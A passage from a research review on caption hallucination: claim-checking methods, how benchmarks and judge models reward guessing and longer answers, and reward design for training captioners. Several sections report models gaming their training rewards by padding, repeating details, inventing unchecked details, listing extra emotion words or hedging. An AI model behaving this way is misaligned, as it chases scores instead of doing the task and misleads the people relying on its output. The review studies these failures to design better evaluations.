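Checking claims separately seems to matter more than having the model revise its caption again. Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-4V to compare its whole caption with the image and revise it. After three rounds, factuality had fallen from 77.1 to 69.8 and coverage from 53.5 to 49.7. They estimate that CapMAS has about the same computational overhead as this kind of self-revision. Each check produces only one token and many checks can run at once, so most of the overhead comes from rewriting the caption.

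### Adding missing details

A system that only removes claims can't add details the draft missed. If the draft omits the two books beside the mug, CapMAS has no claim about them to check. To raise coverage, a system has to examine the source again.

Omni-Detective, the pipeline that Ma and colleagues built for recordings, does this with up to ten rounds of questions. In each round, a language model with no direct access to the recording chooses a tool, such as text recognition or speech transcription, and sends it one question based on the answers so far. Ma and colleagues warn the model in its instructions that answers may be incomplete or wrong, and tell it to compare them and look for contradictions.

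Ma and colleagues tested whether the extra detail was useful by having another model answer questions from the descriptions alone. Adding Omni-Detective to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy from 64.1% to 68.3% on a set of audio questions and from 75.0% to 76.1% on a set of video questions.

Running up to ten rounds for every recording takes a lot of computation. Ma and colleagues therefore used the pipeline to write training descriptions for about 55,000 audio clips and 15,000 videos. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on these descriptions for 46 hours using eight A100 processors. The resulting model, Omni-Captioner, can write a description in a single pass.

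On the test that counts events, Omni-Captioner missed fewer events than the original model and hallucinated half as many. On Omni-Cloze, which tests finer details, most of the detail that Omni-Captioner added was correct, but it was slightly less reliable than the few details that the original model gave.

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectCAP*, use a cheaper way to find missing details. They first have a model caption 30 images that already have human descriptions. The same model then compares its captions with the images and the human descriptions, lists what it invented and what it missed, and condenses the lists into up to five notes of each kind:

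- "Avoid" notes cover common hallucinations, as in "Do not infer object colors when they are ambiguous."
- "Include" notes cover common omissions, such as railings and structural supports on buildings.

For each new image, the model writes one caption with the "avoid" notes and another with the "include" notes. It then merges the two captions while looking at the image again, and follows the first where they conflict. Keeping the notes apart helps, especially for small models. When Min and colleagues put all the notes in one prompt, InternVL3.5-4B's F1 fell from 64.4 to 57.3 on a sample of 100 images.

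The comparison of ReflectCAP with CapMAS covered eight models and used the factuality and coverage scores from Lee and colleagues. The scores for six of the models are below, with factuality first and coverage second.

| Model | Original | CapMAS | ReflectCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6 / 68.1 | 84.2 / 67.7 | 83.8 / 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.9 / 62.6 | 83.1 / 57.2 | 78.0 / 67.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 64.1 / 54.9 | 72.2 / 53.3 | 64.8 / 61.3 |
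| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.5 / 57.8 | 78.6 / 57.5 | 73.7 / 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.9 / 64.0 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 69.9 / 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.2 / 72.5 | 81.0 / 72.0 | 79.2 / 73.8 |

CapMAS raised factuality and lowered coverage on all eight models. ReflectCAP raised coverage on all eight, while factuality rose slightly on five, stayed the same on one and fell on two. ReflectCAP therefore mainly adds detail without adding proportionally more errors, and CapMAS remains the better choice for a user who cares mostly about accuracy. The 30 images came from the same collection as the test images, so the "include" notes may partly reflect what that collection's writers tend to mention.

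ReflectCAP calls the model three times per image. It used 21% to 36% less computation than CapMAS on the three open models that Min and colleagues measured. Adding it to a small model can also use less computation than switching to a larger one. InternVL3.5-4B with ReflectCAP had an F1 of 63.0, close to the 64.3 of the 38B version without it, and used about an eighth of the computation.

Min and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini judge whole captions against those of three reference models. On a scale from −100 to 100, ReflectCAP raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 57.7 to 90.0, above GPT-5.2's 70.0. GPT-4.1-mini was both the judge and the captioning model, which may have inflated the result.

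### Do the gains hold on newer models?

Newer models make fewer errors to begin with, so a method can easily remove more correct detail than false detail. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention Distribution to Information Flow for Hallucination Mitigation*, tested a method that shifts attention towards text tokens that have already absorbed information from the image. It has a balanced mode and a more cautious, focused one. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from 2025, the results were:

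| Mode | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.6% | 9.3% | 56.0% |
| Balanced | 22.2% | 7.0% | 53.9% |
| Focused | 16.4% | 7.1% | 39.2% |

The focused mode has clearly the lowest share of captions containing an error (CHAIRs) because its captions name fewer objects. They mention far fewer of the objects present than the balanced mode's captions do, and their error rate per object (CHAIRi) is no lower. The balanced mode did better on the slightly older Qwen2-VL, where CHAIRi fell from 8.3% to 5.3% and coverage rose from 53.1% to 54.3%. *Focus Matters* (2026) reports that adjusting the vision encoder instead reduced hallucination while generally preserving F1, including on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-2.5.

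On the newest models, many of the hallucinations that a method appears to remove may be scoring mistakes. *CLOSE* (2026) tested a self-checking method on Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of 500 images. The number of hallucinations counted by the CHAIR metric fell from 440 to 137, while caption length changed little, from 318 words to 309. Of the 440 items counted in the original captions, 80 were the word "orange" used as a colour, which CHAIR had taken for the fruit. When the researchers checked the images, they judged that at most 99 of the 440 were objects that were not there.

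The method removed all but two of those 99, which is a real improvement, but about two-thirds of the fall in CHAIR's count came from other items, including a net loss of 24 mentions of objects that were in the image. Coverage may have fallen even though length stayed nearly constant, because other text could have replaced the deleted details.

ReflectCAP is the best evidence that recent models can gain coverage without losing much precision, but the benefit varies widely between models. It raised F1 by 4.3 points for InternVL3.5-38B, by 2.4 for GPT-4.1-mini and by only 0.7 for Qwen3-VL-32B, which already had the highest F1 of the eight models. All eight date from 2025, so it is unclear how much the method would help the strongest models of 2026.

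## How do evaluations reward saying more than a model knows?

A method that reduces false claims can lower a model's score on the tests that developers use to choose between models. Many tests give no credit for declining to answer, so a guess can only help. Others use a judge model to pick the better of two answers, and judge models tend to prefer the more detailed one, even when the detail is false.

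### Why guessing beats abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who bluff in exams. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

Abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model with no information about someone's birthday would average 1/365 of a point by guessing a date and 0 by abstaining.

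The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a model that searches the web before answering. More capable models won't remove the incentive, because some questions have no available answer. For example, a better vision encoder wouldn't reveal what is in the mug in the photograph of the sleeping beagle, because nothing in the photograph shows it.

Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten widely used benchmarks treat "I don't know", though none of the ten tests image description. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model to score answers from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The researchers argue that adding more hallucination benchmarks won't change much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

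### What happens when errors cost points

The researchers tested the effect of error penalties in a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave four models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

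Each table cell shows the result without the safeguard, then with it. The "wrong" and "abstained" figures are calculated from the paper's rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 2 → 21 |
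| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 7 → 14 |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by about two-thirds in three models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. If each wrong answer loses a point, as in the last column, the safeguard improves every model's score.

The penalty also changes the models' ranking. Without the safeguard, Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy by 12 points but the second-highest score in the last column, because it abstained on a third of the questions. The comparison is rough because the researchers used default settings and didn't equalise costs.

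Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in each question, which they call an *open rubric*. For example, the rule might give 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", so that answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above 50%. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE, work this way. If the penalty is hidden, the model has no basis for setting its level of caution, and a model that estimates its own uncertainty well can score lower than one whose caution happens to suit the penalty.

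Stating a one-point penalty for errors improved the models' scores even without the safeguard. The instructions described the penalty as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive. GPT-5 rose from 5 to 18, Grok 4 from 2 to 22, Claude Opus 4.5 from 7 to 14 and Gemini 3 Pro from 43 to 46. Telling the models instead that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess raised Claude's accuracy from 37% to 46%, so part of its low accuracy was due to caution.

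The models still weren't cautious enough when errors carried a penalty of 3 or 9 points. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. With open rubrics, the safeguard raised scores at every penalty tested. It helped slightly even when errors carried no penalty, because the model then chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

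A model can be accurate and still prone to guessing. In spring 2026, the technology blog Live in the Future reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis. That was the highest so far, but when the model didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If that figure covers all the questions it failed to get right, GPT-5.5 answered about 38% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 5%. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones would give it a score of about 19, while a model with 45% right and 15% wrong would score 30 despite its lower accuracy. OpenAI has released newer models since then.

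### From one answer to many claims

The argument for guessing concerns questions with a single answer. To extend it to longer responses, Kalai and colleagues suggest treating any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they note that it would be natural to count the falsehoods. If one falsehood makes the whole description an error, each extra claim adds to the risk. A model can also leave an uncertain claim out of a description and still do the rest of the task, which isn't possible when the task is to give a single answer.

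Whether a doubtful claim pays off therefore depends on the score. Suppose a model is considering one more claim, which will add to coverage if it is true:

| Score | When the extra claim raises the expected score |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Whenever it has any chance of being true |
| F1 | When its probability is above half the current F1 |
| Precision | When its probability is above the current precision |
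| One point if the description has no errors | Never |

Coverage most resembles right-or-wrong grading because it doesn't penalize false claims. Precision and the no-errors rule instead reward a model for saying less, as CHAIR does.

F1 is supposed to balance the two, but it can still reward a claim that is more likely false than true. If a description makes $N$ claims, $T$ of them true, and the source contains $G$ relevant facts, then

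$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{N+G}$$

Adding a claim with probability $p$ of being true changes the expected value to $2(T+p)/(N+1+G)$. This is an improvement when

$$p > \frac{T}{N+G} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

The caption with the invented slippers has an F1 of 0.82, so adding any claim more than 41% likely to be true would raise its expected score. For a description with an F1 of 0.5, the threshold is only 25%. F1 therefore rewards weaker models for including guesses that are less likely to be true.

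The incentive also depends on which claims the evaluator checks. Omni-Cloze, for example, doesn't lower a model's score for invented details that its questions don't cover. Similarly, readers can see when a model answers "I don't know", but not when its caption leaves something out.

### Choosing the longer caption

An evaluator can ask which of two captions is better instead of counting claims. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 6,522 such comparisons between captions by 14 models and by people. Their annotators, graduate students in language processing, followed written guidelines that covered both accuracy and the amount of key information. The researchers then tested how well automatic methods reproduced the human choices.

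One method was to choose the longer caption. The table compares it with METEOR, VDC-Score and GPT-4o as a judge. METEOR measures word overlap with a reference description, while VDC-Score turns the reference into questions and checks the caption's answers. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the models matched the human ranking (1 is a perfect match).

| Method | Agreement on single pairs | Match with human ranking |
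|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer caption | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o with a human reference | 62.7% | 0.94 |
| Another human annotator | 68.3% | – |

Ties count as a third possible result, so 58.5% is further above chance than it looks. On single pairs, choosing the longer caption was only about four points worse than asking GPT-4o, and ten points worse than asking another person. But choosing the longer caption gave the worst ranking of the models in the table. VDC-Score ranked the models much better, even though it agreed with people on fewer pairs.

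The reason is that choosing captions by length leads to the same errors about the same models. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but if one model writes the longest captions, choosing by length gives it a win every time, no matter how accurate it is, and more comparisons don't help. Cheng and colleagues measured this bias by comparing each model's win rate under a method with its win rate when people judged. The average gap was 4.4 points for GPT-4o and 8.2 for METEOR, and the bias was particularly strong for length.

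Length was also less useful for comparing similar models. It matched human judgments 67% of the time for the most unequal pairs of models but only 52% of the time for the closest pairs, on which human annotators agreed with each other 62% of the time.

### When the more informative answer is wrong

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that judge models can score well while making little use of the image. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, where a judge chooses between two answers to a question about an image, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Its good ranking in CapArena therefore may not mean that judge models solve the problem.

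The researchers suspected that judges were choosing whichever answer was more informative, meaning that it went further beyond a minimal reply with facts, explanations or examples. To test this, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. They then split the benchmark by whether people had preferred that answer:

| Answer that people preferred | Share of benchmark | GPT-4o's agreement with people |
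|---|---|---|
| The more informative one | 68% | 85.3% |
| The less informative one | 32% | 26.3% |

When the more informative answer was worse, GPT-4o chose it about three times out of four. If the two kinds of case were equally common, its overall accuracy would be about 56%, the average of its accuracy on each. The researchers confirmed this by rebalancing the data, which lowered the judges' accuracy to around 55%, compared with 50% for random choice.

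The table also implies that always choosing the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would agree with people 68% of the time. GPT-4o, which was given the image, agreed with them slightly less often.

In one example, a judge model compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in an image. One answer correctly said that the name isn't visible, and the other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although when asked the question directly, it correctly replied that the image doesn't show the name. A judge can therefore prefer a wrong answer even when it is able to see the error.

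Longer answers are often more informative, but length doesn't fully explain the bias. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the gap between GPT-4o's two accuracy figures fell from 59 to 45 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 41 to 34.

These gaps may overstate the bias. GPT-4o both sorted the pairs and acted as a judge, so its standard for what is informative affected both steps. Cases where people preferred the less informative answer may also be harder to judge, because the judge has to notice a possibly subtle error. But difficulty alone would push accuracy towards 50%, so it can't explain accuracy as low as 26%.

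The bias may also help to explain why GPT-4o did so well as a judge in CapArena. If better captioning models usually give more correct detail, a judge that favours detail will rank them accurately. That ranking could become unreliable once a developer trains a model to produce details that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are true.

### Are longer captions simply better?

People may choose longer captions because they are better, and CapArena offers some support for this. Its annotators had instructions to ignore length, penalise invented objects strictly and, between captions of similar quality, mark down one that was noticeably too long. The longer caption still won more often than chance, so length probably correlated with something the annotators valued.

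Testing whether that was information requires varying length and information separately. Kapur and colleagues did this by making padded and merged captions, like those of the three girls playing a video game, for 5,000 COCO images. They compared these with the original human captions and with captions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the images. The padding could add almost no information, as when the caption for a photograph of a man eating a hot dog explained that a hot dog is "a popular food item".

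They measured specificity with CLIPScore, an automatic score for how well a text fits an image. For each caption, they ranked all 5,000 images by this score and recorded the rank of the caption's own image. A rank of 1 means no other image fitted the caption better.

| Caption | Average rank of the correct image |
|---|---|
| Padded | 34.2 |
| Original | 26.8 |
| Merged | 12.2 |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 |

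The merged captions remained more specific than the original and padded ones after the researchers adjusted for length. Padding made captions slightly less specific, perhaps because the model behind CLIPScore was trained on the original captions. Among captions of the same type, longer ones were more specific if people had written them, but length was not linked to specificity in GPT-4o-mini's captions.

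Asking GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible made its captions shorter and slightly more specific. A 200-character limit also shortened them, but they were less specific than captions of the same length from the first prompt. Models may therefore choose details better without a fixed length limit.

People also preferred more informative captions. When the study's 30 participants chose the caption they would rather receive if they couldn't see the image, they preferred merged captions to both padded captions and the originals, after adjusting for length. Differences in readability and word frequency didn't explain the result. In a second study, participants judged which caption was more specific, and the captions they rated as more specific were also more popular in the first study.

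The objection is partly right, because people seem to like longer captions for the information in them. But length is still a poor measure of quality because captions can be padded. The experiment also doesn't show what people prefer when the extra details are false, because the captions came from human descriptions and contained few errors. CLIPScore offers some protection against false details. When the researchers had a model change one detail in each of 37 accurate captions, the average rank worsened from 17 to 31. But a false detail could still improve a caption's rank if it happened to be distinctive.

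### Comparing answers at equal length

One remedy is to compare models at the same output length. AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark scored by a judge model, has a version that statistically adjusts for length. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, a paper from the data company DatologyAI, the adjustment raised the benchmark's agreement with a large human-voted ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

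The adjustment only works if models produce answers of similar length. DatologyAI tried to compare its 4-billion-parameter model with Qwen3.5-4B, but only 2.2% of Qwen's answers fell within the range of lengths that covered most of the DatologyAI model's answers, so any estimate of how Qwen would perform at those lengths would have been guesswork.

Controlling for length may also take deserved credit from a caption that is longer because it mentions more of the image. The results for judge models show that a judge can still prefer false detail when captions are equal in length.

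A more direct approach is to make the judge check the details. In Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, the judge first corrects both answers against the image and merges them into a single reference. It then compares the original answers with that reference. GPT-4o's overall agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. In cases where people preferred the less informative answer, agreement rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. Judging took about twice as long on the one model the researchers timed.

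The reference has to include the details in the candidate answers. When the judge wrote its own answer first and used that as the reference, overall agreement fell slightly, to 65.1%, because the judge rejected correct details that its answer had left out.

### Separate scores and explicit penalties

Reporting precision and coverage separately shows the effect of saying too much, though it doesn't remove the incentive to do so. DatologyAI tested its own models, which were trained to be concise, and the wordier Qwen3.5 models on two captioning benchmarks. CAPability checks whether a caption mentions certain objects, while DetailCaps checks whether the caption's claims are correct.

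| Model | CAPability (coverage) | DetailCaps (precision) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datology 2B | 67.2 | 90.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| Datology 4B | 73.8 | 96.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.5 | 93.2 | 86.9 |

The two small models have nearly equal averages, but one covers much more and the other is correct much more often. The DetailCaps judge had reference captions instead of the images, so it may have marked some of Qwen's correct extra details as errors.

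Separate scores for coverage and precision don't determine how much coverage is worth a given loss of precision. An explicit penalty for unsupported claims sets this trade-off in advance. Suppose each supported claim about the beagle photograph adds 1 point and each unsupported one subtracts $L$ points. The accurate long caption scores 9, "A dog on a sofa" scores 2, and the caption with invented details scores $9-3L$. The caption with invented details therefore beats the short one 6 to 2 when $L=1$, but scores 0 and loses to it when $L=3$.

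A penalty is only as strong as the judge that applies it. If the judge catches a share $q$ of false claims and gives the rest a point each, the average cost of a false claim is

$$qL - (1-q)$$

If an accepted claim earns one point and the judge catches only half of the false claims, a one-point penalty for each caught claim just cancels the points earned by the ones the judge misses. For false claims to lower the score on average, the penalty $L$ must be greater than $(1-q)/q$, where $q$ is the share of false claims the judge catches. If the judge catches only a fifth of them, the penalty must be more than 4 points. A model would also lose that many points whenever the judge wrongly rejected a true claim.

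Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on short questions, so it is unclear how well models would adjust a whole description to a stated penalty. They also point out that people rarely specify a penalty in their requests. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties but keep guessing when someone asks what is in a photograph. Evaluations therefore also need some ordinary requests, scored with a penalty that suits the intended use.

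## Can training rewards balance accuracy and coverage?

Training rewards can balance accuracy and coverage if both errors and omissions lower the reward. A model penalized only for errors learns to say less, while rewarding only coverage leads it to pad its descriptions. Models can still exploit a balanced reward, and the final test may miss this because it often uses the same judge model that scored captions during training.

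### How reinforcement learning trains a captioner

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several captions for one image, and a program or judge model gives each a score, called the *reward*. Training then makes captions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If four captions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the model becomes more likely to write captions like the first two.

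Because this method compares captions only with each other, a bland caption can be rewarded if the others are worse. Suppose a judge scores captions of the sleeping beagle out of 10, taking off 2 points for each false claim and half a point for each omission. "A dog on a sofa" omits eight facts and scores 6. The caption with invented details makes three false claims, omits one fact and scores 3.5. The accurate long caption would score 9.5, but if the model rarely writes one, training mainly teaches it to prefer the short caption to the one with invented details.

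### Training on a hallucination metric

The simplest reward is an existing metric. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023, on COCO photographs. They rewarded one version for the precision of its object mentions (1 − CHAIRi) and another for F1, which also counts coverage.

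| Reward | Precision | Coverage | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| Precision | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| F1 | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

Rewarding precision alone and rewarding F1 both raised precision by about 20 points. But the precision-only reward cut coverage of objects by 51 points, while the F1 reward cut it by only one.

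Training with the F1 reward still shortened captions, from an average of 110 tokens to 81. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the removal of redundant or invented details, but their reward counts only objects, so it doesn't measure whether correct details of other kinds were lost too. In one example, the original caption of a skier mentions orange flags, which the researchers didn't mark as invented. The new caption omits the flags and ends with "a serene and focused atmosphere". Neither change affects the reward, because flags and atmospheres aren't among COCO's 80 kinds of object. Each result also comes from a single training run.

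### Comparing captions one difference at a time

A judge model can assess much more than objects, but giving a single overall score can also reward saying less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares such scores with rewards based on individual claims. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on two million images captioned by Gemini 3 Pro. They then trained copies of the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 images with different rewards, sampling eight captions per image.

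For two of the copies, Gemini 3 Pro scored each whole caption from 0 to 10, using a reference caption for one copy but not the other. Both copies quickly earned high rewards as their captions became much shorter. They hallucinated less but omitted more, especially the copy scored without a reference. The paper shows these trends in charts and gives no exact counts.

The scoring instructions may be partly responsible. The researchers told the judge to consider coverage but to penalise hallucination more than omission. They didn't test an overall score with more balanced instructions.

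The claim-based rewards use the same judge in a different way:

1. The judge lists the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, which Gemini 3 Pro also wrote.
2. It checks each difference against the image. Either caption may be right, or both, or neither.
3. It records any error on each side and rates its severity. Style errors are minor, omissions are medium and false claims are major, with weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6.

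The reference only suggests what to check, so the model can win a disagreement with it. Suppose the judge finds three differences between two captions of the beagle photograph:

| Difference | Model's error | Reference's error |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a pair of slippers | 1.6 | 0 |
| The model omits the side table | 1.25 | 0 |
| The reference calls the red ball blue | 0 | 1.6 |
| Total | 2.85 | 1.6 |

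If $D$ is the number of differences, and $E_m$ and $E_r$ are the error totals of the model and the reference, the two rewards are

$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_m - E_r}{2 \times 1.6\,D}, \qquad R_{\text{actor-only}} = 1 - \frac{E_m}{1.6\,D}$$

Here the relative reward is 0.37 and the actor-only reward, named after the model in training (the "actor"), is 0.41. The relative reward gives the model credit for the reference's errors, including omissions, so it encourages the model to add correct details that the reference lacks. The actor-only reward ignores those errors. If the judge finds no differences, both rewards take a fixed neutral value, so a vague caption can't get the maximum reward by giving the judge nothing to dispute.

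### What the claim-based rewards changed

The researchers tested the trained models on 160 images with captions written by people. Gemini 3 Pro compared each model's caption with the human one and counted missing facts. It counted a claim as a hallucination only when the image contradicted it.

The relative reward kept omissions low. The actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in omissions. Captions from the final model trained with the relative reward averaged 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 missing facts, and 111 of the 160 contained at least one hallucination. When Gemini 3 Pro checked the same captions without the human captions for reference, it found an average of only 0.97 hallucinations and 0.44 missing facts, so the counts depend heavily on whether the checker has a reference.

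Results on the CAPability benchmark also favour the claim-based rewards. These are F1 scores:

| Training | Average | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Overall score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Overall score, without reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 |
| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 |

Training the model on overall scores made it worse, particularly at counting objects. Training it on the relative reward improved it and raised its counting score above Gemini 3 Pro's 48.5, though Gemini 3 Pro still had a higher average, at 75.7.

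The severity weights control the balance between the two kinds of error. If the reference mentions a detail that the model is unsure about, the model can omit it at a cost of 1.25 or guess and risk a cost of 1.6. When the two captions are otherwise equally good, guessing pays if the guess is more than 22% likely to be right. With equal weights, a false claim costs no more than an omission, so any guess is worth making. The researchers trained the relative version with three sets of weights, before adding a penalty for hedging:

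| Weights (minor, medium, major) | Guessing pays above | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The percentages are calculated from the weights, and the other figures come from the paper. As the penalty for false claims increases, hallucinations fall and omissions rise. Splitting the score into claims therefore lets a developer choose a balance between the two, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

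### Different rewards for the middle and the end

Hu and colleagues designed PAGER after finding that contradictions peak in the middle of a caption and that vague sentences collect at the end. It scores a caption against the same kind of weighted claims, drawn from a detailed human caption, and is the sum of four terms:

- **Claim coverage.** Each reference claim that the caption supports earns its full weight, and each one it contradicts loses half its weight. Omitted claims count as zero. The total is divided by the combined weight of all the claims.
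- **Supported detail in the middle.** Fine details and relationships earn an extra 30% if they are correct and appear in the second or third quarter.
- **A penalty for vague endings.** The caption loses up to 0.2, depending on the share of sentences in its last quarter that contain nothing a reader could check.
- **A length budget.** A caption may have 512 characters plus 100 for each reference claim. Going over costs 0.05 times the logarithm of one plus the excess.

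The first term penalizes wrong guesses lightly. A correct claim adds twice as much as a contradicted one subtracts, so a guess about something in the reference raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. For fine details in the middle, the threshold is about 28%.

The reward also misses some false claims. The judge, Qwen3-8B, reads only text, so it compares the caption with the reference and not with the image. If a caption invents a pair of slippers and the reference doesn't mention slippers, the caption doesn't contradict the reference. At the end of a caption, the invented slippers would also avoid the penalty for vagueness, because they are a specific detail.

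Hu and colleagues used PAGER to train Qwen3-VL-4B. They compared the resulting model with a version fine-tuned on existing captions and with CapRL, an earlier method that rewards a caption when a language model can use it to answer questions about the image. They also tested PAGER with parts of its reward removed. In the table, the "middle rise" is $D_{\text{mid}}$, the rise in contradictions from the first quarter to the middle, in percentage points. The other columns describe the last quarter.

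| Training | Middle rise | Supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.6 | 29.0% | 29.8% | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on captions | 9.1 | 29.6% | 26.7% | 43.7% |
| CapRL | 12.5 | 39.5% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| PAGER | 3.6 | 43.6% | 23.5% | 32.9% |
| PAGER without the middle reward | 10.3 | 41.8% | 24.1% | 34.1% |
| PAGER without the penalty for vague endings | 3.9 | 37.4% | 24.8% | 37.8% |
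| PAGER without the length budget | 4.7 | 40.8% | 25.2% | 34.0% |
| One reward that grows towards the end | 3.7 | 40.2% | 29.1% | 30.7% |

PAGER made the ending more specific and more accurate. Among the non-generic sentences in the last quarter, the share that were contradicted fell from 51% to 35%. When the middle reward was removed, the middle rise returned in full and was slightly larger than in the original model. Removing the penalty for vagueness mainly made endings vaguer. The last row shows why the middle and the end need separate rewards. A single reward that grew towards the end produced the fewest generic sentences there, but more contradictions than any other version of PAGER.

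PAGER doesn't score highest on every measure of whole captions. On the 400 ImageInWords images, its DCScore F1 was 0.526, above the original model's 0.507 but below CapRL's 0.552. Its captions averaged 412 tokens, compared with 257 for the original model and 475 for CapRL. When a judge model compared pairs of captions, it chose PAGER's in 96% of the 430 comparisons that had a winner. Those comparisons were spread across three rival models, so if the judge compared all 400 images for each rival, almost two-thirds of the comparisons were ties.

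### Padding and repetition

Hu and colleagues added PAGER's length budget because the model, when rewarded only for coverage, repeated or reworded heavily weighted details. A fixed length limit stopped this but cut too much detail from descriptions of complex images, so they tied the limit to the number of reference claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* also describes repetition as an error that its judge should mark, although the judge's printed instructions don't mention it.

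Rewards based on answering questions have a similar weakness, because a model can write long, redundant captions to increase the chance of covering an answer. *CapRL++* (2026) adds a length penalty to discourage this. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, found that when they rewarded only the number of questions a caption answered, the reward kept rising late in training while correctness dropped markedly. They suggest that the model was inventing details that no question covered. They added a second reward, for which a judge checks each of the caption's claims against the image.

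In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model trained to name people's emotions learned to list many emotion words, because each extra word might match the correct answer. The researchers added penalties for answers longer than the reference answer.

Padding can even consist of correct details. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, found that their model raised its measured coverage with true but redundant details missing from the reference. Their reward, CuRe, now gives such details half credit and limits how many can count towards coverage. If $C$ is the number of reference claims, $M$ the number the caption matches and $U$ the number of correct extra details, coverage is

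$$r = \frac{M + 0.5\min(U,\, C-M)}{C + 0.5\min(U,\, C-M)}$$

The caption in the earlier example states only two of seven reference facts but adds 20 true, trivial details. DCScore gives it a recall of 81%, while this formula gives it 47%, and adding more trivia wouldn't raise the 47%. CuRe's precision term also gives extra details only half credit, so the trivia would lower precision from 100% to 55%. An empty caption gets a precision of zero, so a model can't earn high precision by writing nothing.

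CuRe's results on coverage depend on the test. On DREAM-1K, a video captioning benchmark, the trained model had higher precision than the model it started from (48.2% compared with 33.4%) but slightly lower recall (36.3% compared with 38.3%). On VCapsBench, which asks questions about the caption, coverage rose from 71.5% to 78.6%. Some of these changes may come from the ordinary fine-tuning that preceded reinforcement learning.

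### Does a penalty on "possibly" discourage honest uncertainty?

A model can also avoid errors by not committing to an answer, as in "possibly a beagle or a spaniel". *CoRe* (2026) reports similar behavior in web search, where a model trained to rewrite queries learned to add hedging clauses covering several possible meanings because these slightly raised its reward.

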